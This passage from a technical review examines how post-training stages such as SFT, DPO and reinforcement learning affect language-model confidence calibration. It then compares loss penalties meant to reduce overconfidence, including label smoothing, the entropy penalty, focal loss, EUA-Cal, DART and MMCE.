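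Some of the models may also be mislabeled. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that description is complete, Vicuna's 14.2% reflects SFT alone. The link for the Tülu model listed under DPO goes to a checkpoint that Huang and colleagues identify as the final one, produced after reinforcement learning with correctness rewards.

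### Released models before and after tuning

The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not after. Because the plots cover only the start and end of post-training, they cannot show which step caused the change. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in an RLHF model a year earlier.

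Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a broader comparison with six open models: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion. They gave each pretrained model MMLU questions in a plain prompt, then gave the same prompt to the released assistant. Finally they tested the assistant with its chat template, the formatting that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. Confidence was the answer probability. The averages over the six models were:

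| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Assistant, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Assistant, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The Brier score also got worse, so the harm to the models' probability estimates outweighed the gain in accuracy.

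Post-training made calibration worse in all six cases, but by very different amounts. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smaller Gemma model. Without that Gemma model, the average increase would be 9.3 points. The increase evidently depends on the developer's recipe, the size of the model or both.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured confidence using P(True), a stated percentage and a stated phrase instead of the answer probability. Every assistant was worse calibrated than its pretrained version on all three measures. The chat template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it worsened calibration in three assistants and improved it in the other three.

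In a chat format, an assistant's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each assistant a question and one of the four options, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and had it rate how likely the option was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the assistant's own answer, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a phrase expressing confidence. The assistants rated all four options in turn, so most of the answers attributed to them were ones they had not chosen.

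Only one of the four options is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, their sum averaged roughly 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's. The difference between turns also appeared on grade-school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

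Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest correcting it without training, by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. The prompts for stated percentages also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one case, "the answer" in the other), which may account for part of that gap. The ownership test covered only finished assistants, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning creates the bias.

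Another way to isolate the damage is to keep the assistant's answers and change only the model that scores them. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, fed each assistant's answer to its pretrained version and used the average token probability there as the confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, this changed ECE as follows:

| Assistant | ECE from its own probabilities | ECE from the pretrained model's |
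|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 |

The answers were identical in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities. Post-training had distorted the assistant's own confidence signal but left a usable one in the older model. That signal was much weaker on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where ECE remained between 0.23 and 0.32 after the change of scorer.

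### Which stage is to blame

Researchers need a checkpoint from the end of each training stage to separate the stages' effects. The Allen Institute for AI has published such checkpoints for Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, calculated the Tülu checkpoints' ECE on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Huang and colleagues asked the checkpoints 22,267 factual questions with short free-text answers and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a geometric-mean token probability of at least 0.95. The last two rows of the table come from Huang and colleagues' shares of confident right and wrong answers.

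| Measure | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | Correctness-reward RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, medical questions | – | 14.9% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Confident errors, factual questions | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Share of factual questions answered with confidence of 0.95 or more | 7% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Share of those confident answers that were wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

On the medical questions, DPO hurt calibration most visibly, adding about ten points to ECE and raising the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.282. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 9.5% for the older pretrained Llama 3 8B on the same test. If the Llama 3.1 version had a similar ECE, SFT added about five points before preference tuning began.

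On the factual questions, more of the overconfidence came from SFT. Confident errors increased more than thirteenfold from the pretrained model to the final one, but much of that increase came from the model answering confidently more often, whether right or wrong. The error rate among confident answers is a fairer measure of calibration, and at this threshold it should be no more than 5%. The pretrained model met that standard, but SFT doubled the error rate to 8%, and DPO raised it by nearly as much again. The last stage added less than two percentage points.

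The entropy of the model's first answer token, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, also fell at every stage, from 3.6 before post-training to 2.8 after SFT, 2.2 after DPO and 1.9 after reinforcement learning. A model that knows more should be more certain, so lower entropy alone doesn't show miscalibration. But the error rate among confident answers rose, which suggests that the model's certainty grew faster than its knowledge.

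A second series of models, built on Mistral-7B, shows how easily the choice of measure can mislead. Huang and colleagues counted 186 confident errors before post-training, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The count fell after SFT because the model's answers averaged about eleven tokens instead of three, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" pulled the average probability below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the pretrained one 1,341. The Tülu models all answered in about three tokens, so their figures are easier to compare.

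This paper's exact counts warrant caution because its tables are inconsistent. Three tables give 97, 63 and 186 confident errors for the pretrained Mistral model. One table shows the pretrained models as more accurate than the assistants, and another shows the reverse. The order of the stages is therefore more credible than the size of the differences between them.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the increase came from the chat template. They gave three assistants either their normal template or the bare prompt used for the pretrained models:

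| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Assistant, bare prompt | Assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changed weights account for most of the effect, but their figures support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly. About half of Mistral's increase remained under the bare prompt, compared with about a third of Qwen's and 15% of Llama's. In the MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, the template accounted for only 2.7 of the 15.8 points of added ECE. The results probably differ because a template can affect a free-text answer more than it can affect a single-letter one. Comparing a pretrained model on a bare prompt with an assistant in a chat could therefore make an effect of formatting look like an effect of training.

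Evidence from other models confirms that preference tuning isn't the only cause of miscalibration. Tan and colleagues compared Olmo 2 checkpoints on TriviaQA and found that every post-training stage left the model worse calibrated than the pretrained version. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and others (2023) had already identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes.

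Results for reinforcement learning vary with the task. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematics and found that correctness-reward training made them more confident and increased their overconfidence. The models were already poorly calibrated before this training, with an ECE above 0.3. The same kind of training left Tülu's ECE on medical questions unchanged. Calibration may worsen most on tasks similar to the training tasks, but no study here tests that directly.

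Overconfidence can also make an error harder to detect. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to questions on which the assistants had made confident errors, and the same wrong answer came back for 68% of the errors. They also measured how well semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models but 0.51, close to chance, for assistants, and rescaling the scores would not reverse that drop.

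### The same data under three objectives

In published checkpoints, each training stage changes both the objective and the data, so a rise in ECE after DPO could come from either. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, held the data fixed. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same seven tasks, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each question. They measured confidence as the answer probability on classification tasks and as a yes-or-no version of P(True) on mathematics and trivia.

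| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both. Only DPO lowered AUROC, and by just 0.021. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays as high as before. That would account for most of the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. Under DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so confidence itself must have become somewhat better matched to accuracy.

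The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which limits what the experiment can show about the original damage to calibration. Its confidence was already close to 0 or 1 on most answers. On TriviaQA, fewer than 6% of its answers had confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after SFT. Its confidence had little room to become more extreme, so the mild effects of DPO and GRPO don't show that either would be harmless to a well-calibrated model.

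The DPO run also differed from usual preference tuning because it paired correct answers with wrong or empty ones, so the preferred answer was always right. Human raters may prefer an answer for its tone or length, and a model tuned on their choices can become more confident for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xie and colleagues therefore tested DPO's objective under unusually favourable conditions.

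The success of SFT here seems to conflict with the Tülu results, where SFT made confident answers less reliable, probably because the training examples differed. Tülu's SFT stage used about 940,000 examples chosen to make a general assistant. Xie and colleagues used labelled answers to the same kinds of questions as in the test, along with examples in which the model judged whether an answer was right. Cross-entropy on such examples trains the confidence that the researchers later measure. For mathematics and trivia, they trained on the model's own correct solutions, which also protected its accuracy. Fine-tuning on the original grade-school mathematics solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

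SFT can therefore damage or repair calibration, depending on its data. In this experiment, it reduced ECE by nearly four fifths without a calibration penalty.

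## Penalties that flatten the output distribution

Developers who fine-tune on general instruction data can't count on having the test-like examples that Xie, Liu and Yao used to repair calibration. As a safeguard, they can change the loss to discourage certainty on every example, which takes little extra compute. Label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss all do this, without comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right.

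### Label smoothing

Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. Label smoothing moves a little of that target to the wrong answers. With K options and a smoothing rate ε, the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the right option and ε/K for each wrong one. The loss is

−Σ_k t_k log π_k

where t_k is the target for option k and π_k is the model's probability for it. At a rate of 0.1 with four options, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. Apart from a constant, the same loss is

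(1 − ε) · cross-entropy + ε · KL( u ‖ π )

where u is the uniform distribution. Label smoothing is therefore a calibration penalty with a uniform target and a weight λ of ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11 at a rate of 0.1.

The gradient of the loss for each logit is π_k − t_k, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the right option is π_k − 1, which stays negative however close π_k gets to 1, so the logit keeps rising. With smoothing, the gradient changes sign once the right option's probability passes 0.925, and further training lowers the logit. At the best fit, the right option is 37 times as probable as each wrong one, so its logit is higher by ln 37, or about 3.6.

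Smoothing limits the gap between logits much less when it covers a language model's whole vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the target is 0.9 for the right token and less than one in a million for each other token, so the best-fitting gap between the right logit and the others rises to about 14. This matters on a multiple-choice test, where researchers rescale the probabilities of A to D to sum to 1. A model that exactly fits the four-option targets has 92.5% confidence in the right answer, while one that exactly fits the 128,000-token targets has 99.9997%. Smoothing over the vocabulary can still help on new questions, because training stops raising a memorised token's probability once it reaches 90%.

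### The entropy penalty and focal loss

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalise certainty more directly. Their loss rewards entropy, H(π) = −Σ_k π_k log π_k, which grows as the probability spreads over more options:

cross-entropy − λ · H(π)

Apart from a constant, −H(π) equals KL(π ‖ u), so the only formal difference from label smoothing is the order of the two distributions. That order changes which logits move. The penalty's gradient for option k is

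λ · π_k · ( log π_k + H(π) )

This gradient is positive for the leading options, so training lowers their logits. Because of the factor π_k, an option with almost no probability hardly moves. Label smoothing, by contrast, raises the probability of any token that falls below its small target, even if that token would be an absurd answer.

A penalty of the same weight λ limits confidence more when there are more options. If p is the probability of the right option, the loss is lowest when its logit exceeds each of the others by 1/(λp). At λ = 0.1, this allows 99.99% confidence with four options but only about 77% with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, because spreading a little probability over so many tokens adds a lot of entropy. A weight chosen on multiple-choice questions may therefore be far too strong for free text.

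Pereyra and colleagues aimed to improve predictions, not calibration. On a small language model of that period, label smoothing reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 78.4 to 76.6, and the entropy penalty reduced it to 74.7. Label smoothing was slightly better in translation. The best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 on one image test to 2.5 in translation, so each task needed its own search. They also describe a version that doesn't penalize uncertain predictions because it applies the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold, but the threshold must also be tuned.

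Focal loss, which comes from object detection, has no separate penalty. It shrinks the loss on examples where the model already gives the right answer a high probability:

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

At γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger γ, the gradient for the right logit is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

At γ = 2, this factor is 0.60 when p is 0.5 and 0.03 when p is 0.9, so the model's confidence in an answer it has already learned grows very slowly. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss never reverses the gradient on a single example, so enough passes over the same data could still push p close to 1.

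Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, but the losses used in all three methods are not. For the earlier example of a large set of two-option questions that the model can't tell apart, the table shows the confidence that minimises the expected loss, depending on how often the preferred option is right.

| Preferred option is right | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, λ = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
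|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59% | 59% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 88% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 99.995% | 100% |

With unlimited fresh data, each method would make a calibrated model underconfident on the first two rows. The methods improve calibration only when they offset overconfidence from another source, such as memorised training answers. The right penalty strength depends on how much overconfidence there is to offset, which the loss doesn't measure.

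### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested whether smoothing can protect a language model during SFT. Like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they found that released instruction-tuned models were more overconfident on MMLU than their pretrained versions. They then fine-tuned pretrained models themselves on three public instruction sets, with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. Smoothing changed ECE on MMLU as follows:

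| Model | Alpaca data | Tülu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

ECE also fell on tests of everyday reasoning and school science, and accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. These reductions in ECE are large for such a small change to the loss. On the everyday-reasoning test, however, the Alpaca results for Mistral and Gemma are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.

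The benefit was not the same at every size. Among Llama 3 models, smoothing clearly helped at 8 billion parameters, but much less at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the final layer, which turns a list of D internal numbers into a logit for every token in a vocabulary of size V. They prove that the entropy of the output can't fall below a floor that behaves roughly like

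V · e^(−ρ√D)

where ρ reflects how large the final layer's weights and inputs can be. A small model with a large vocabulary has a higher floor. If the floor keeps it from becoming overconfident, smoothing has nothing to correct.

The proof doesn't show that real models come near this floor. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and D = 2,048, the size of the smallest Llama model tested, the full formula gives a minimum entropy of about 2 out of a possible 11.8 when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 0.5, the minimum is below 0.001, too low to prevent any overconfidence. The explanation therefore works only if ρ is small.

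Gemma 2 2B is also an awkward case, because it has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a D of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to Gemma's cap on logit size, which they say lowers the floor, but by their own formula smaller logits should raise it. The weaker gains in small Llama models may have a simpler cause, such as less memorisation during fine-tuning.

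Smoothing can also use a lot of memory, because computing the loss requires every logit in the vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens on Gemma 2 2B, the standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a version that used 1,164 megabytes, almost the same as an efficient version of ordinary cross-entropy, so memory is no longer a reason to avoid label smoothing.

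A follow-up from January 2026, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, asked whether smoothing also helps in languages that are missing from the tuning data. It tested similar models on translations of MMLU into 42 languages. These are the average ECEs before and after tuning on OpenHermes:

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned without smoothing | Tuned with smoothing |
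|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Smoothing brought all three models close to their pretrained calibration without any extra data in the other languages. For example, ordinary tuning raised confidence on questions in Yoruba, which is absent from the tuning data, but left accuracy unchanged. Smoothing prevented much of that rise in confidence.

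On a harder test in 29 languages, with up to ten options per question, smoothing helped less. It lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.159 to 0.153 when the model was tuned on OpenHermes, and from 0.163 to 0.148 when it was tuned on Tülu 3. The pretrained model already had an ECE of 0.143, so most of the miscalibration was there before instruction tuning.

### Does smoothing hide the errors?

A uniform target lowers confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones. If label smoothing lowered both equally, temperature scaling could achieve the same result without retraining. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) argue that the effect is worse because smoothing lowers confidence more on right answers than on wrong ones.

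Their argument follows from the gradient for the logit of the model's most probable option. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing changes this gradient by ε(1 − 1/K) if the option is right and by −ε/K if it is wrong. With four options and a rate of 0.1, the changes are +0.075 and −0.025. Training moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the logit down when the option is right and slightly up when it is wrong. If q is the chance that the option is right, the average change in the gradient is ε(q − 1/K), so the downward push is strongest where the model is most likely to be right.

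A model that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would still rank its answers correctly, since confidence rises with accuracy in every column of the earlier table. Xia and colleagues argue that real networks fit some parts of the data better than others, and that the uneven push then disturbs the ranking.

Xia and colleagues trained image models from scratch, varying only the amount of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models had to classify every image, but increased them when the models could abstain on the images they were less confident about. Stronger smoothing increased these errors further. On ImageNet, with the error rate on accepted images limited to 1%, the smoothed models could classify almost none of the images. Dividing each image's logits by their norm after training largely undid the harm.

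This is good evidence for large image models, but a language model has already learned far more when fine-tuning starts, and it trains for far fewer passes, so smoothing may harm its ranking less. The two language-model studies above don't show whether it does, because they evaluate smoothing by calibration error, which can fall even as the ranking gets worse.

One response is to apply the penalty only where overconfidence arises. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that much of the overconfidence comes from training examples the model already knows. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions with different mixtures of known and unknown facts. When they used only known facts, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when they used only unknown facts. After 600 steps, AUROC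 was 0.77 for the model trained on known facts and 0.85 for the model trained on unknown facts. Deleting known examples did not reliably help, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one question set and worsened it on another.

CogCalib keeps all the examples but adds label smoothing or an entropy penalty only when the model's loss on an example is below a threshold. This rule identified known examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice sets and 84% on open-ended ones. For Llama 3 8B, average ECE on multiple-choice questions was 65% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% lower than after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling therefore seems to have removed only about a fifth of the error here, although it largely corrected the calibration of the model Kadavath and colleagues tested.

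CogCalib only partly answers Xia and colleagues' objection. It drops the −0.025 change on examples the model gets wrong, so ordinary cross-entropy can lower the probability of those wrong answers at full strength, but it keeps the larger +0.075 change on examples the model gets right. Wang and colleagues show that the choice of training examples affects the ranking, but their AUROC comparison doesn't test the penalty.

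### An earlier checkpoint as the target

Another response is to replace the uniform target with one that differs from question to question. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that ECE often reaches its lowest point early in fine-tuning and then climbs, although accuracy barely improves. Their method, EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the model from the early stage and penalises later versions for departing from its predictions:

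cross-entropy + α · KL( π_early ‖ π ) + β · KL( q ‖ π )

The first penalty uses the early model's answer probabilities, while the second uses its internal features, which are the lists of numbers it computes before producing an answer. EUA-Cal averages these features over the training questions that share an answer letter, then converts the similarity between a new question's features and each average into the distribution q. The recommended weights α and β are between 0.1 and 0.3.

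The early predictions and q are fixed during training, so the whole loss is equivalent to cross-entropy with a blended target:

( label + α · π_early + β · q ) / ( 1 + α + β )

Unlike label smoothing, EUA-Cal sets a higher target for the right option when the early model was more confident in it. With the second penalty switched off and α = 0.2, the target is 99% if the early model gives the right option 95%, and 92% if it gives it 50%. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 would set both targets at 92.5%.

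The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on three sets of science questions, with confidence read from the answer letters. Each cell shows ordinary ECE, then ECE with equal-count bins, in percentage points. Mixup blends pairs of training examples, and MIT is a variant designed for calibration. The evidential method trains the model to output how much evidence supports each option.

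| Training method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 / 17.1 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 6.4 / 6.1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 15.2 / 15.5 | 3.8 / 5.4 | 3.2 / 5.6 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 13.0 / 12.9 | 4.3 / 4.9 | 4.5 / 4.8 |
| MIT | 6.5 / 7.1 | 5.9 / 5.8 | 4.5 / 4.3 |
| Evidential method | 4.0 / 10.0 | 2.5 / 5.8 | 2.3 / 5.9 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 2.2 / 2.6 |

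Label smoothing halved ordinary ECE on SciQ, but with equal-count bins the error fell only from 6.1 to 5.6. Overconfident and underconfident answers probably fell into the same wide bins near the top of the scale, where their errors cancelled out, as one would expect if a uniform target lowered confidence too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. EUA-Cal's gains are nearly the same by both measures, which suggests that its targets follow the difficulty of individual questions.

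EUA-Cal's advantage over simpler losses is smaller on other models. On Qwen3 8B, ECE on ARC-Easy was 2.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.3 with EUA-Cal and 1.2 with focal loss. Label smoothing raised it to 3.9, apparently because the model answered 97% of those questions correctly and its confidence needed little reduction. On Llama 3.1 8B, label smoothing had slightly lower ordinary ECE than EUA-Cal on two of the three datasets, but EUA-Cal had clearly lower ECE on both when measured with equal-count bins.

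Results on unfamiliar questions were similar. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 25.4 points on a test of common sense. Label smoothing reduced this to 21.8, focal loss to 19.5 and EUA-Cal to 12.5. Even with EUA-Cal, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a user to trust the model's confidence figures.

Xie, Tang and colleagues also replaced the early checkpoint with a later one that was more accurate but worse calibrated. ECE on ARC-Easy stayed at 6.6 points, no better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the quality of the target matters. The best target on both ARC sets was the pretrained model itself, which agrees with earlier findings that pretrained models are often well calibrated.

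Two simpler methods, early stopping and temperature scaling, could achieve part of the same gain. In one run on SciQ, the early Llama 3 8B checkpoint had 93.0% accuracy and an ECE of 2.8 points, compared with 93.4% and 6.3 points at the end of training. EUA-Cal averaged 93.9% and 2.2 points on that set, so early stopping gave most of the calibration gain with slightly lower accuracy. Temperature scaling was not among the baselines, but the labelled validation questions needed to choose the early checkpoint could also be used to fit a temperature.

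The language-model results also lack AUROC. Xie, Tang and colleagues report it only for image models, where it measures how well confidence identifies images from a different dataset. The equal-count results make it less likely that EUA-Cal simply lowers all confidence scores, but they don't show that the method helps a user identify wrong answers.

### Internal directions linked to ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, penalise changes inside the model instead of its output probabilities. They reasoned that a model should be less confident when a question has several readings, and that it may already represent this ambiguity internally. To find that representation, they ran pairs of sentences through each model, one ambiguous, such as "John and Anna are married", and the other with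 one reading made explicit, such as "married to each other". For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they used the average difference between the two sets of activations as the direction representing it.

Their method, DART, then fine-tunes the model while allowing its activations at one layer to move freely along those directions. Movement in any other direction incurs a penalty:

(1 − p) · cross-entropy + p · ‖ change outside the ambiguity directions ‖²

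p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the method needs labels. The penalty dominates when p is high, and the loss is mostly ordinary cross-entropy when p is low. For a one-token answer, the first term has the same form as focal loss with γ = 1. DART could therefore beat plain fine-tuning simply because it puts less weight on answers that already have high probability.

A control with random directions keeps the same weighting, so it separates the two explanations. The comparison below uses Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that often have more than one reading. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The decision score measures how useful confidence is for choosing when to trust an answer, and F1 measures how closely the answers match the reference wording.

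| Method | SmoothECE | Decision score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Plain LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

The ambiguity directions made a difference, since random directions did no better than plain LoRA. But plain LoRA removed about nine tenths as much calibration error as DART did. The decision score was practically the same for both, so on this test the extra penalty would give almost no help to a user deciding which answers to trust. DART's answers also matched the references less well.

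On MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, DART was again better calibrated than both plain LoRA and random directions, with little change in accuracy. Results were broadly similar across seven models. This supports the choice of directions, but Nikas and colleagues caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself. They also did not test directions for uncertainty or difficulty, which might work better.

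Nikas and colleagues also applied temperature scaling and three other rescaling methods, all of which greatly reduced calibration error without fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA or DART still had higher decision scores after the same rescaling. Fine-tuning therefore improved something that rescaling could not, but plain LoRA also produced this improvement, so the penalty explains little of it.

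The gains also depended on the measure of confidence. The confidence that models stated as a number was far less well calibrated than their answer probabilities, and fine-tuning generally improved it less. DART improved Llama 3.3 70B's decision score for stated confidence on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA.

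## Penalties that compare confidence with correctness

Developers who use label smoothing or focal loss have to guess how strong to make it, because neither loss measures how often the model is right at a given confidence. A loss that includes both confidence and accuracy could stop adjusting confidence once the two match. Xiao and colleagues' penalty for retraining preference-tuned models includes both, but most such penalties come from image classification. ECE is the obvious candidate for the penalty, but it changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. Accuracy on the training set is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new questions.

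### Making calibration error trainable

Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, so a loss is useful only if it changes smoothly with confidence. With ten bins, an answer at 79% confidence counts fully towards one bin, and an answer at 81% counts fully towards the next. The slope of bin membership is therefore zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) points out that accuracy also stays constant and then jumps, because it depends only on which option has the highest probability.

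One slope remains, because each answer's confidence contributes to its bin's average. But it has the same size for every answer in the bin, right or wrong, and it abruptly changes sign when the average confidence crosses the bin's accuracy.

Kumar and others (2018) avoided bins altogether. As *ESD* (2023) explains, their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) uses a kernel, a function that gives two answers a high weight if their confidences are close and a low weight if they are far apart. For a batch of m answers,

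MMCE² = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) · exp( −|pᵢ − pⱼ| / w )

where w sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. RankECE multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers in a similar way, whereas MMCE does so for every pair.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets seven right. Each right answer has an error of −0.1 and each wrong one an error of 0.9, so the average error is 0.2. All the weights are 1, so MMCE² is 0.04 and MMCE is 0.2, the same as ECE. If nine answers were right, the errors would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

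In the first case, the penalty lowers all ten confidences equally, including those of the seven right answers. It corrects the overall level of confidence, but the model must learn from the main loss which answers deserve more confidence.

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but let each answer belong to several at once. An answer's share in bin j, whose centre is cⱼ, is

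uⱼ(p) = exp( −(p − cⱼ)²/T ) / Σ_k exp( −(p − c_k)²/T )

With five bins and T = 0.01, an answer at 62% confidence belongs 69% to the bin centred on 0.7 and 31% to the bin centred on 0.5. As its confidence rises, its share moves gradually from the lower bin to the higher one. The size, accuracy and mean confidence of each bin are then weighted sums:

Sⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ)

Aⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ) · yᵢ / Sⱼ

Cⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ) · pᵢ / Sⱼ

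soft-binned ECE = Σⱼ (Sⱼ/n) · |Aⱼ − Cⱼ|

As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary ECE. Karandikar and colleagues treat the right-or-wrong marks yᵢ as fixed numbers, while *Meta-Calibration* smooths them too. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the *Meta-Calibration* version approximates ECE more closely and produces models with lower ECE.

Both approaches require tuning the penalty weight λ. MMCE also requires tuning the kernel width, and soft-binned ECE the number of bins and T. *ESD* proposes a measure with no internal settings, but λ still has to be tuned.

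Any penalty that groups answers also trades noise against bias. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) notes that binned averages are less noisy but more biased than single outcomes, and that soft bins fall in between.

### Certainty when right, uncertainty when wrong

Another family of losses sorts predictions into four groups. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) count a prediction as accurate or inaccurate and, depending on whether its entropy is below a threshold, as certain or uncertain. Their accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss (AvUC) is

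log( 1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU) )

where n_AU is the number of accurate but uncertain predictions, n_IC the number of inaccurate but certain ones, and so on. The loss falls when the model is certain and right, or uncertain and wrong. To make it trainable, Krishnan and Tickoo replaced the counts with smooth sums. An inaccurate, certain prediction with confidence p and entropy H, for example, adds (1 − p)(1 − tanh H) to n_IC. The function tanh squeezes entropy into the range from 0 to 1.

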